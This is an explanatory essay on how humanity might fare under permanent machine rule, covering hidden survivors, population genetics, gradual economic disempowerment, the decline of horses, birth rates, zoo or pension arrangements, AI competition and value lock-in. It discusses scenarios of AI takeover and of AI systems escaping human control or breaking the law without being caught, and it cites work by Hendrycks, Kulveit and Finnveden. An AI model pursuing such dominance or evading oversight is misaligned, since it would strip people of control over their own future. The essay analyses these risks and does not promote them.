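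Survivors of a single disaster usually become safer as the years pass, but under a hostile ruler the danger may never fall. If a hidden settlement has a 1 per cent chance each year of being found and destroyed, its chance of lasting 500 years is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 0.7 per cent. With a tenth of that yearly risk, its chance of lasting 500 years rises to 61 per cent, but its chance of lasting 5,000 years is only 0.7 per cent.

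Hiding also conflicts with what a population needs genetically. Five thousand people living together need fields and fires that a satellite can see. Thirty-three bands of 150 would be harder to find, but if they avoided each other for safety, each would be a closed population with an effective size of perhaps 50. *F* would then reach 18 per cent within 500 years. Traill and his co-authors note that conserving a fragmented species depends on the fragments exchanging genes, but every marriage between hidden bands would require a journey that the machines might notice.

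A bunker or a submarine can protect people from a danger that passes before the food runs out. But the machines would still control the planet when the survivors came out, and conditions might have changed. Waste heat from the machines' industry would eventually reach every refuge on Earth. One team in the tournament imagined an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, which would affect people even in remote parts of the Sahara.

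The raccoon argument works better for survivors the machines know about and ignore. A secure ruler might well leave a few thousand villagers alone, because it would gain almost nothing by killing them. AISafety.info adds the condition that the villagers don't start rebuilding civilisation, which a cautious ruler could enforce by limiting their numbers or tools.

Even without such a limit, recovery would take farmland, metal and fuel. People have already mined much of the easily reached coal and ore, and the machines would own the remaining mines and probably the scrap. The survivors might then stay at a few thousand for a very long time, but one epidemic or one change in the machines' plans could wipe them out.

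### Keeping people, or only their genes

A ruler that wanted the species to continue could manage with remarkably few people. In another formula that Allendorf and his co-authors give, the effective size depends on how unequal families are:

*N*<sub>e</sub> ≈ (4*N* − 2)/(2 + *V*)

Here *N* is the number of people in a generation and *V* is the variance in how many children they have. When chance alone determines family size, *V* is about 2 and the effective size is close to *N*. If everyone has exactly two children, *V* is 0 and the effective size is nearly 2*N*. A keeper could reach an effective size of about 500 with 250 breeding people, compared with the 5,000 adults that Traill and his co-authors recommend for a wild population.

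The keeper would have to control how many children each person had, and it could do even better by choosing the couples. Marin and Beluffi cite evidence that careful pairing can sustain a laboratory colony of 25 pairs of animals almost indefinitely, but they call doing this with people morally questionable. Livestock show that a managed population can survive below the long-term threshold, though people still have to manage the animals' genetic defects. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* puts the effective size of Swedish Mountain cattle at about 130 and notes that hardly any livestock breed reaches 1,000.

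Freezing sperm, eggs or embryos would reduce the number further, because inbreeding builds up with each generation and they don't reproduce while frozen. Marin mentions in *HERITAGE (2017)*, an earlier paper on the same simulation, that starship designers have considered sending embryos instead of a living crew. A machine could go further and store only the genetic sequences. A human genome has about three billion letters and takes up less than a gigabyte, so 5,000 of them would fit on a few ordinary disks. To bring people back, the machine would have to make the DNA, grow the embryos without mothers and raise the first children without human parents.

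If the last living person died and only genome sequences on disks remained, it would be hard to say that humanity had survived, because a sequence only describes someone who could be made. The case for survival would be stronger if there were frozen embryos, which are living human tissue. Many people would say that a plant species survives as seeds in a vault. In either case, extinction also requires that nobody is born afterwards, so whether humanity was extinct would remain unsettled for as long as the machines could still use what they had stored to make people.

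If the machines used the data on the disks to create children after 10,000 years, those children would be *Homo sapiens* by any biological test. They could learn Portuguese from recordings and cook from old recipes, but all of it would come from the machines. Someone who mainly wants there to be humans in the distant future might find this almost as good as unbroken survival, but someone who wants their own family or people to continue would have lost nearly everything they cared about. Until the first child was born, the machines could still wipe the disks.

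## Could humanity die out under machines without being killed?

People might also die out because they could no longer afford food or had too few children to replace themselves. Machines could then end up with the whole planet without killing anyone or breaking a law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies look after people partly because they can't run without them.

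### How people could become unnecessary

Employers need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so other businesses profit by growing food and building houses. If machines do the work for less, people earn less and make up a smaller share of customers. Businesses may then make more money by selling electricity, chips and minerals to other machine-run businesses than by selling bread. This could happen even if nobody disliked people. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals and might go bankrupt.

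Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday obedience. A government that let its population starve would lose revenue and might face a revolt. If machine-run companies paid the taxes and machines staffed the army and police, the government would have much less to fear. Oil states are a partial precedent. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their citizens more easily than rulers who have to tax them, though they still need human police.

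Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through human minds. A custom that ruined or killed the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, criticizes most of the paper but thinks it is right about this. Once machines do the work and produce most films, books and conversation, harmful ideas no longer have to die out with their followers. A movement that called farming a waste of land could flourish even as it left people hungry.

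Each of these losses makes the others worse. Companies with few human customers lobby for laws that suit machines, and a government that no longer needs human taxpayers has less reason to refuse. Machine-made media can make the new laws look sensible, so voters may ask for more of them. Countries also compete, and one that reserved land and power for its people could fall behind one that didn't. People might keep the vote and still be unable to afford food, land or energy. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive this for long.

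### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that a society would slide towards disaster with so little opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that every feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe makes the problem worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them and fight over it. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods.

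Resistance would work best early on. General strikes and mutinies are powerful when a country needs workers and soldiers, but they achieve little once machines do both jobs. People may also lose the skills they would need. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes an argument by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) that people delegate decisions to AI because they are slower at making them, then get out of practice, which makes the decisions increasingly hard to take back. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect that people would fight back rather than gradually lose control without a struggle, but not that they would win.

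Davidson doubts that the process would reach everybody. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If their AIs were honest and did what they asked, the AIs would warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and the leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite having well-aligned AIs is about ten times less likely than either a few people holding nearly all power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

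Kulveit and his co-authors reply that the person nominally in charge of an institution often ends up serving it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. One critic answers that the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a takeover followed by a series of surrenders than a quiet decline. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it.

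Humanity is much more likely to survive if the last few owners keep control of the machines. If a thousand families still controlled them, everyone else might starve or live on charity, but the species would survive. The economy alone could cause extinction only if it ruined the owners as well.

### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Comparative advantage means that people could gain from trade even with machines that are better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on. Many economists nonetheless expect it to let people keep earning a living.

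Suppose a machine can check 100 invoices or design 10 circuits in an hour. A person can check 10 invoices in an hour but needs 100 hours to design one circuit. The person is slower at both jobs, but by much less at invoices. In a ten-hour day, the person can check 100 invoices, which frees an hour of machine time for 10 more circuits. Both sides can therefore gain if the person does the invoices.

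But nobody will pay more for that day's work than the price of an hour of machine time. If companies can keep building machines until an hour costs only what it takes to run and replace them, say $1, the person earns at most $1 a day. If a day's food costs $5, the person starves despite gaining from the trade. As *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* explains, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though comparative advantage applies to them too.

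The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still be very well paid. In the same example, if computing power stayed so scarce that an hour of machine time cost $1,000, a day spent checking invoices could be worth up to $1,000 too. People would keep their jobs because machine time would be worth more on other work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how scarce machines would be. A reader of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, which also defends human wages, points out that the world already makes 90 million cars a year, and expects that making humanoid robots at a similar rate would be a shock for human workers.

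Land could be a problem even if wages held up for decades. Matthew Barnett sets out the reasoning in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, using a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers, human or machine, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker would produce. If the number of workers and the amount of capital are both multiplied by *k* while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *k*<sup>−*c*</sup>.

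With *c* at 0.1, a thousand times as many workers and a thousand times as much capital would halve the wage. Technology would only have to become twice as productive to make up for it, which is why Barnett thinks wages might rise for many years. If the number of workers grew a thousandfold but capital didn't grow, the wage would drop by 94 per cent with *a* at 0.6.

Barnett expects the limited supply of land eventually to lower wages more than better technology raises them, because technology can't improve for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup> in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2025 he gave a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred. He doesn't conclude that people will starve, since they could live on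 dividends, welfare or charity.

Before the industrial revolution, when pay fell too low to live on, workers died of hunger, labour became scarce and pay recovered. Machines that can do all the same work remove this limit on how far wages can fall, because employers can replace the workers who die with machines that need less. By a rough calculation, a hectare of good farmland feeds about five people, whose bodies run on about 500 watts in total. The same hectare under solar panels would supply about 100,000 watts on average. If a machine needed 1,000 watts to do one person's work, the hectare could support a hundred machines instead of five people, and the machines' employers could outbid the farmer for the land.

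Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh give a more conditional forecast in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into tasks of different complexity and suppose that machines take over the simplest first. For a given amount of labour and capital, wages rise at first because automation makes people more productive at the tasks they still do, then fall as too many people crowd into too few tasks. Wages may rise for ever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if machines can do everything. A planet run by superintelligences would be very close to that collapse case, apart from jobs such as sport and companionship in which customers insist on a human.

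Korinek also argues that goods could still find buyers if nobody earned a wage. In an earlier model, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), he treats machines as agents that use resources as well as supply work. Machines can then provide all the demand themselves, for chips, power and spare parts, and their competition for scarce land or energy can make people poorer even as total output grows.

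### What happened to American horses

Horses have already lost a competition with machines. The number on American farms fell from a peak of 21.4 million in 1915 to 10.8 million at the start of 1939, according to a yearbook entry reprinted as *1938* (2013). Their average value fell by a fifth, from about $106 before the First World War to $84. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, written for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) found that the combined number of horses and mules fell by 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958.

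Farmers kept using horses for as long as tractors could do only some of the work. The Fordson, a small tractor whose price Henry Ford cut from $625 to $395 in 1922, was good at ploughing but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* explains that farmers began replacing horses on a large scale only after International Harvester brought out a tractor in 1925 that could do both. This is roughly the pattern in Korinek and Suh's model, where the last remaining tasks that machines can't do keep wages up.

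Making horses cheaper couldn't save them, because they still had to eat. White reports that horses and mules ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow. A *Book review* (2007) of Gregory Clark's economic history *A Farewell to Alms* also notes that horses became unemployed when their work was worth less than their feed. Farmers later used much of the land that had fed horses for other purposes. The usual reassurance is that cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on new industries, which creates new jobs. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that, by this reasoning, horses should have found new jobs too.

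Not all the horses and mules died of old age. In 1940, the number slaughtered for animal food was only 6 per cent of the yearly fall in their population. Csorba records that this share averaged about 40 per cent from 1948 to 1958, and that most of the meat went to dogs and cats. So although the decline was economic, owners increasingly killed animals they no longer needed. American horse numbers recovered to about 5 million by 2001, but mostly because people enjoy riding them.

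The replacement of horses by tractors is strong evidence that workers can lose nearly all their economic value within a few decades, and that trade doesn't prevent it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to people, because horses couldn't vote or own tractors, and farmers decided whether they bred.

### Living on property

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people could do well just by owning things. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that AIs would be so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. Even if they freed themselves from their owners and kept everything they earned, they would take little of the economy's income, and people who owned land, buildings and companies could collect much of the rest. If the economy doubled every year, $10,000 of shares that grew with it would be worth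 about $10 million after ten years.

But most people own very little. Hanson accepts that AIs and their owners would gradually become richer relative to everyone else, and that a sudden change would be worth worrying about. Davidson adds that governments could tax the machines' income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. People with no shares would then depend on this tax.

People who do own shares could still end up with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose machine-run companies reinvest everything and grow by 30 per cent a year, while a family spends a little of its income and its wealth grows by 27 per cent. After fifty years the family is 155,000 times as rich, but its share of all wealth has fallen by more than two-thirds. It can buy far more of anything machines can make, but if land prices rise as fast as total wealth, it can afford less than a third as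 much land as before. Davidson thinks cautious people might lose out in a similar way, because they would start fewer AI companies and hand less over to machines than their neighbours.

A family that kept its farm could ignore the price of land, as long as somebody upheld its title and didn't tax the farm at its market value. Kulveit and his co-authors reply to Davidson that everything would come to depend on the state. A worker robbed of all their savings can go on earning, but in a world without wages everyone would be like a pensioner, who may go hungry if the pension is lost.

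If machines controlled the courts and the police, they would decide whether to enforce people's property rights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and a machine economy on the same planet could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. Capable enough machines might then ignore human property rights and set people's incomes at any level they liked, possibly zero. The paper's survey of taxes and basic incomes assumes that this doesn't happen.

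In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, discusses his proposed remedy, which is to let AIs legally own property too. He argues that they would then have something to lose if the system broke down, and that robbing people would set a precedent that threatened their own holdings. The argument has some force while human and machine property are thoroughly mixed, since nobody could easily seize one without disturbing the other. But owners have often respected one another's titles while taking everything from outsiders. American settlers bought and sold land among themselves under strict rules, yet they dispossessed the people who already lived there. Machines could likewise respect one another's property and seize people's, since they could tell which owners were human.

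### Too few children

People with plenty of money and secure property could still dwindle by having few children. Where nearly all children survive, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The world average is now slightly above that. South Korea's was 0.72 in 2023.

At one child per woman, each generation is half the size of the one before, assuming that half of all babies are girls and everyone survives to adulthood. Eight billion people would fall below a thousand after 23 generations:

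8,000,000,000 / 2<sup>23</sup> ≈ 954

At 30 years per generation, that takes about 690 years. Ten more halvings would leave roughly one person, though a population that small would probably die out sooner from bad luck or inbreeding. The table gives the same calculation for other birth rates.

| Children per woman | Each generation compared with the last | Generations until fewer than 1,000 people are left | Years |
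|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 95% | 310 | 9,300 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 56 | 1,680 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 23 | 690 |
| 0.72 | 36% | 16 | 480 |

Artificial companions could lower the birth rate by replacing human partners. Suppose women who become mothers have 2.3 children on average. If 13 per cent of women never have children, the average for all women is 2.0. If companions led 57 per cent to stay childless, it would fall to 1.0, even though mothers had as many children as before. This is a possibility more than a forecast. Birth rates in most rich countries fell below replacement for other reasons, long before artificial companions existed, and it is hard to say how much difference companions would make.

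Tegmark's Descendants scenario combines robotic children with a worldwide one-child policy. By the calculation above, the "graceful exit" Conn describes would take around seven centuries, from the first robotic child to the last thousand humans. Nobody alive at the start could know whether the machines would still treat people kindly at the end.

### What could stop the decline

Over many generations, differences in birth rate between groups matter more than the average. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a community whose women have four children each, and all the children stay and have families of the same size. The community starts with 800,000 members and doubles every generation, while the rest of the population halves. After seven generations, or about 210 years, the community has grown to 102 million and the rest have fallen to 62 million. The total population reaches a low of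 about 165 million and then grows again.

Groups a little like this exist. The Amish, a Christian farming people in North America, have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000, and ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have about six children each. But some children leave such groups. If half of the imaginary community's children left and lived like everyone else, the community would stay at 800,000 forever instead of doubling. That would still prevent extinction, because the community would keep supplying the outside world with people. It would shrink only if fewer than two children per woman stayed.

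Humanity would die out through free choice only if every group on Earth chose to have too few children for centuries. That seems unlikely, because the people who most want children despite every distraction are the ones who leave descendants, and they tend to pass on their beliefs and perhaps some of their temperament. Machines that could tailor a companion to each person might tempt even the Amish. But they would have to keep succeeding with nearly everybody, and a single community that refused the companions could reverse the decline.

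A ruler could prevent the recovery by limiting births, as Tegmark's one-child policy does, but then people would no longer be dying out by choice. The price of land could have the same effect without any policy. If machines bid up the price of farmland, the people most willing to have children would be among the first unable to feed them, because large families need more food and most communities with large families have little capital and live by work that machines could do.

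## How might people live under lasting machine rule?

Machines that fed people and let them raise children could prevent the slow decline that poverty or low birth rates might cause. They would also decide how many people lived, where, and for what purpose. Writers have imagined four main arrangements, which differ mostly in the machines' reason for keeping people alive.

| Arrangement | Reason for keeping people | Numbers it favours | Breeding | Movement | Knowledge |
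|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock or pets | Usefulness or affection | As many as the machines can use or enjoy | Machines decide | Machines decide | People learn what their role requires |
| Reserve or zoo | Interest in the species | A few thousand may be enough | People decide in a reserve, machines in a zoo | Free up to the fence | Machines decide what gets in from outside |
| Pensioners | Law, or a sense of duty that engineers gave the machines | As many as taxes can support | People decide | Free on Earth | Open, though machines know far more |
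| Partners | A shared need for a cool planet | No particular number | People decide | People decide | Both sides share what they know |

### Livestock, exhibits, pensioners and partners

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a partly satirical 1863 letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state", because people depend on their animals and are mostly kind to them, and machines would likewise depend on people to build, fuel and repair them.

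Butler saw that this would change if machines learned to reproduce without help, but he thought that was very far off. Machines that ran their own mines and factories would have no more use for people than farmers had for horses once they owned tractors. Butler ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a fictional author calls even comfortable domestication "dishonourable".

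Machines might keep people in a zoo or a reserve if they found them interesting, even if people weren't useful. The zoo is the harsher version. In Conn's summary of Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario, the captives feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In a reserve, the machines would guard a boundary and mostly leave the people inside alone.

In *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec (1993) hopes that robot labor will support everyone generously. If robots do all the farming and manufacturing, he argues, companies will fill warehouses with goods that nobody has the wages to buy. He proposes taxing the companies to pay everyone a pension, with a retirement age that falls gradually until it reaches birth. Only humans would vote. Engineers would build the law into the machines' motives, including a duty to band together against any machine that breaks it. People could turn themselves into superintelligent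 robots, but they would have to give up their vote and pension and leave Earth with a severance payment.

Moravec points to Kuwait and other Gulf states, where foreign workers did most of the labour and citizens seemed content, as evidence that people can live happily without needing to work. But he did not think the market would provide such a life by itself. In his later book *Robot*, quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he writes that competing robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. He adds that taxes could prevent this, "perhaps for a long while".

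Moravec's pensioners formally still rule, since they set the taxes, but he also expects companies to understand their customers so well that they steer them as adults steer toddlers. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he thought people would own the companies only nominally and might end up like pets or animals in a nature reserve. The pensioners would be living under machine rule once they could no longer raise a tax that the companies opposed, and they might not notice the change.

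The idea of a partnership between people and machines came from James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things together regulate the Earth's climate, a system he called Gaia. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicts machines that think 10,000 times faster than people but need the same cool planet. In an extract published in Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he argues that people and machines will not go to war because they need each other.

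The organisms that keep the planet cool are mainly plants, plankton and microbes, and people have lately been warming it, so machines could preserve the whole of Gaia and leave humans out. They might not need Gaia for long either. The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years, which by the formula for waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.7 °C, so machines would have plenty of time to build sunshades or move. Lovelock says only that machines will need organic life "initially at least", and he compares people under their rule to the plants at Kew Gardens and to a much-loved pet.

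### Chickens, dogs and gorillas

People already rule over other species, with widely varying results. About 27.6 billion chickens are alive at any time, more than three for every person and more than any other bird in history. Yet farmers typically kill meat chickens at about six weeks old, when they could have lived for years. They slaughter around 76 billion a year. Butler, writing before factory farming, assumed that people's meat-eating had made animals happier on the whole.

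Common estimates of the world's dog population range from 700 million to a billion, or several thousand dogs for every wolf. The dogs with the best care often have the least freedom. A pet dog gets regular meals and a vet, but its owner decides when it goes out and whether it has puppies, and breeders have produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. Most of the world's dogs roam freely and choose their own mates and routes, but many die young of disease or under cars.

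Mountain gorillas have more freedom than chickens, but there are far fewer of them. In the 1980s, only 240 were known to live in the Virunga Mountains, one of their two homes. A 2016 survey found 604 there. Mongabay's *Mountain gorilla census reveals further increase in numbers* (2019) credits the recovery to more than three decades of "extreme conservation", in which rangers protect gorilla families every day. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* adds the 459 that surveyors found in the other population in 2018, for a total of 1,063. Conservationists began recounting that population in 2025 (IGCP, 2025).

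The gorillas find their own food, choose their own mates and go where they like within the parks. Their numbers grew because of people's continued efforts, but a thousand animals in two separate groups is still fewer than geneticists recommend for the long term. Senckenberg, the German natural history institution, reports a recovery score of only 25 per cent.

These cases show that population size, welfare and freedom can vary independently. Machines might keep ten billion people in windowless dormitories, or let 50,000 roam Tasmania and treat their injuries. The first group would be much safer from inbreeding and chance disasters, but most people would probably rather belong to the second.

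The treatment of animals also casts doubt on Butler's hope that usefulness would bring kindness. Chickens are extremely useful, and farmers keep so many in such poor conditions because customers want cheap meat. Usefulness protects a species' numbers better than it protects the individuals. If machines wanted something from people in bulk, such as examples of human behaviour, they might have a reason to use as few resources as possible to get it.

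### Where the comparison fails

The animals that people keep are a biased sample, because nearly all of them were useful or appealing to people, while many species that were neither have disappeared. The lives of chickens and dogs can therefore suggest how people might live if machines kept them, but not how likely machines are to keep them.

People, unlike gorillas, can also read about what their ancestors had, compare it with what they have, and plan to get it back. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes Silicon Valley's visions of the future, argues that almost nobody wants AIs to take over, and complains in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that supporters of machine rule have hardly considered how the change would unfold among billions of people who don't want it. A ruler with such reluctant subjects might restrict what they could study or say to one another.

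Language could also make people's lives better than an animal's. A vet has to guess what a gorilla wants, but a machine could ask people what they want, and they could complain if it got this wrong. How much this helped would depend on whether the machine cared about their wishes or only about their health and population size.

A ruler could also change what people want. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs, about a future in which a small human elite runs all the machines. The elite keeps everyone else healthy, gives them hobbies, and alters their minds or bodies so that having no purpose no longer bothers them. Kaczynski was writing about human rulers, but machines could do the same. People have spent thousands of years breeding fear and aggression out of farm animals. If machines did this to humans, a survey might find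 that everybody was happy, but it would be very hard to say what that proved.

### What could end the protection

Torres (2026) doubts that any of these arrangements would last. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres considers a world run by posthumans, beings that far surpass today's humans, whether they began as people or as software. There, ordinary people would do nothing useful and would take up space and resources that the rulers could use for something they valued more. Torres asks why anyone would expect the rulers to put up with this for more than a brief moment.

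A species can survive even when it is useless to a more powerful one and in its way. Mountain gorillas do no work and occupy fertile land in one of the most crowded rural areas in Africa. People protect them partly because tourists pay to see them, but also because many people would be ashamed to lose them. Torres's question is worth asking anyone who assumes coexistence without giving the rulers a motive for it, but it has possible answers, including the slight concern and the bargains that might lead a machine to spare people in the first place.

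A motive for protection can also fail when the land becomes more valuable. Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary had about 450 wild oryx in 1996. Poaching and habitat loss reduced them to 65, and the government then cut the reserve by 90 per cent and planned to look for oil and gas there. In 2007 UNESCO removed the sanctuary from its World Heritage List, the first site it had ever removed. Machines whose industry kept doubling would face the same temptation repeatedly and would have to resist it every time.

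Competition could remove the motive altogether. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that evolution can happen without genes, in any population whose members differ, where new versions resemble old ones and some versions spread faster than others. AIs meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects the AIs that spread fastest to be "selfish" in the biologist's sense, meaning they increase their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For instance, an AI that obeys the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law.

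Hendrycks then argues that the usual causes of kindness in nature would mostly not lead AIs to be kind to people. Animals return favours, but people would have none to offer AIs. Animals also help their relatives, and people are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Finally, groups whose members help one another can defeat groups whose members don't, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including humans.

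How quickly competition would displace machines that protect people depends on how much protecting people slows their growth. Suppose these machines and their rivals start with equal shares of all resources, and the protectors fall behind by 1 per cent a year. Their share drops to 27 per cent after one century and 0.7 per cent after five centuries. But if the machines collect energy from all round the Sun, letting the Earth keep its sunlight would mean giving up only about one part in two billion of that energy. If the protectors fell behind by that fraction each year, they would take 1.4 billion years to shrink to half their rivals' size.

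The danger from competition is therefore greatest early on, while most industry is still on Earth and people need a large share of the available land and energy. Hendrycks could reply that the protectors' disadvantage is larger than the little sunlight they give up, because a machine with scruples about people may have other scruples too, and lose fights that a ruthless machine would win.

Moravec's own scheme has this difficulty. He expects some companies to fail and leave behind space divisions that voters can't reach and whose built-in laws gradually lose importance. Former humans who settle in space are free of such laws from the start. Both groups compete, and slow members get eaten. He hopes that decency will last because a good reputation is valuable to beings who live for ever. But a machine could earn a reputation for dealing honestly with other machines while treating people badly.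 Moravec also suggests that the law-abiding companies on Earth could defend the planet, yet he predicts that the space economy will grow faster than theirs, so the defenders would become steadily weaker relative to the machines they were guarding against.

Even without rivals, a ruler's goals might drift as it redesigned itself. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime. If each redesign had a one-in-a-million chance of removing the ruler's commitment to people, that commitment would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million redesigns (0.999999<sup>1,000,000</sup>).

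### How a commitment could last

Machines could also keep an institution's values from drifting by means no human institution has had. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and the replacements see things differently, and because founders don't live to explain to later generations what their constitution meant.

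An AI doesn't have to die, so the institution could store a complete copy of the original system and switch it on for advice on hard cases. It could also have the original examine every new design before giving that design any power. Even over a million redesigns, small changes could not build up unnoticed, because each version would be compared with the first.

Storage errors are easy to correct by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If a passage in one copy has probability *p* of becoming corrupted between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies out of three go wrong is

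3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>

If *p* is one in a thousand, this chance is about one in 330,000. With five copies, the chance that at least three go wrong is about one in 100 million. Storing the copies in different places, or on different planets, stops one fire or asteroid from destroying them all.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate, intelligent action could then bring such an institution down. The second possibility matters because copies protect against accidents but not against a ruler that decides to rewrite all of them. A ruler that truly valued people would have a good reason not to rewrite them, because a future version of itself that didn't value people would let them die. A ruler that spared people only for convenience would probably prefer to remain free to change its mind.

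The institution would also need to be so powerful that no rival could overthrow it, which conflicts with Hendrycks's assumption of many competing AIs. He thinks a varied population is more likely than one dominant system, because different users want different things and progress will probably be gradual. But he accepts that enough coordination could stop natural selection. Rivals that agreed to enforce a single treaty could be as stable as a sole ruler.

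Lock-in would preserve a bad arrangement as reliably as a good one. If the machines were originally instructed to keep a billion people healthy, and the instruction didn't mention freedom, checks against the stored original might let them keep people in the dormitories forever. Long protection requires a stable commitment, but people might need to be able to change that commitment to have a tolerable life.

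### Ten thousand years of safety

A simple formula shows how reliable the protection would have to be. If the chance that it ends is *h* in each period, the chance that it lasts for *n* periods is

*S* = (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the protection has a 1 per cent risk of failing in each century, its chance of lasting 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, about 37 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. For the protection to have a chance *S* of lasting *n* periods, the risk in each period can be at most 1 − *S*<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

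| Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Highest risk per year | Highest risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 145 |
| 90% | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 950 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

People under lasting machine rule would need protection for longer than most human promises have lasted. Yellowstone, often called the world's first national park, dates only from 1872. Dogs have lived with people for at least 14,000 years without any such promise, and so many separate communities kept them that no single decision could end the arrangement. Several independent machine powers might protect people in the same way. If each of ten powers had an even chance of abandoning its humans, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all ten doing so would be 1 in 1,024. But competition could push them all in the same direction, which would make that chance higher.

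Whether the risk of people losing the ruler's protection falls over time matters much more than how high it is at first. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every later one, because the ruler defeats its rivals and secures its commitment to protecting people. The chance that the protection lasts for ever is then about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a century, people are almost certain to lose their protection within ten thousand years.

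Someone who doesn't know which kind of ruler to expect should average the chances of lasting protection under each, not the risks per century. Suppose there is an even chance that the ruler has locked in its commitment, with a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, or that competition keeps the risk at 10 per cent. The locked-in ruler would have a 99 per cent chance of protecting people for ten thousand years and the other would have almost none, so the overall chance is about 50 per cent. Averaging the risks first gives about 5 per cent per century, which would wrongly put the chance at 0.6 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is about which kind of ruler people would get, and the first few centuries would probably settle that.

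## Should people hand over control willingly?

While people still have control, they might get a machine ruler with a lasting commitment to them by choosing one and handing control to it. Whether they should became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. Both sides would prefer a kind machine ruler to extinction, but they disagree about whether a safe life under a ruler that nobody could ever remove would be a success or an existential catastrophe.

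### Safe, rich and powerless

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most widely used definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Such a risk threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

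Neither definition mentions who is in charge. Suppose machines end disease, make everyone rich and help people build happy and varied societies on a billion planets, but never let a human overrule them. This is probably not a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life has reached a desirable future. Now suppose the machines keep ten billion people rich on Earth and never allow anything else to happen. Everybody might be content, but nearly everything that could have come later would be lost. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome a flawed realisation, in which a civilisation reaches the height of technology in a form that is dismally and permanently flawed.

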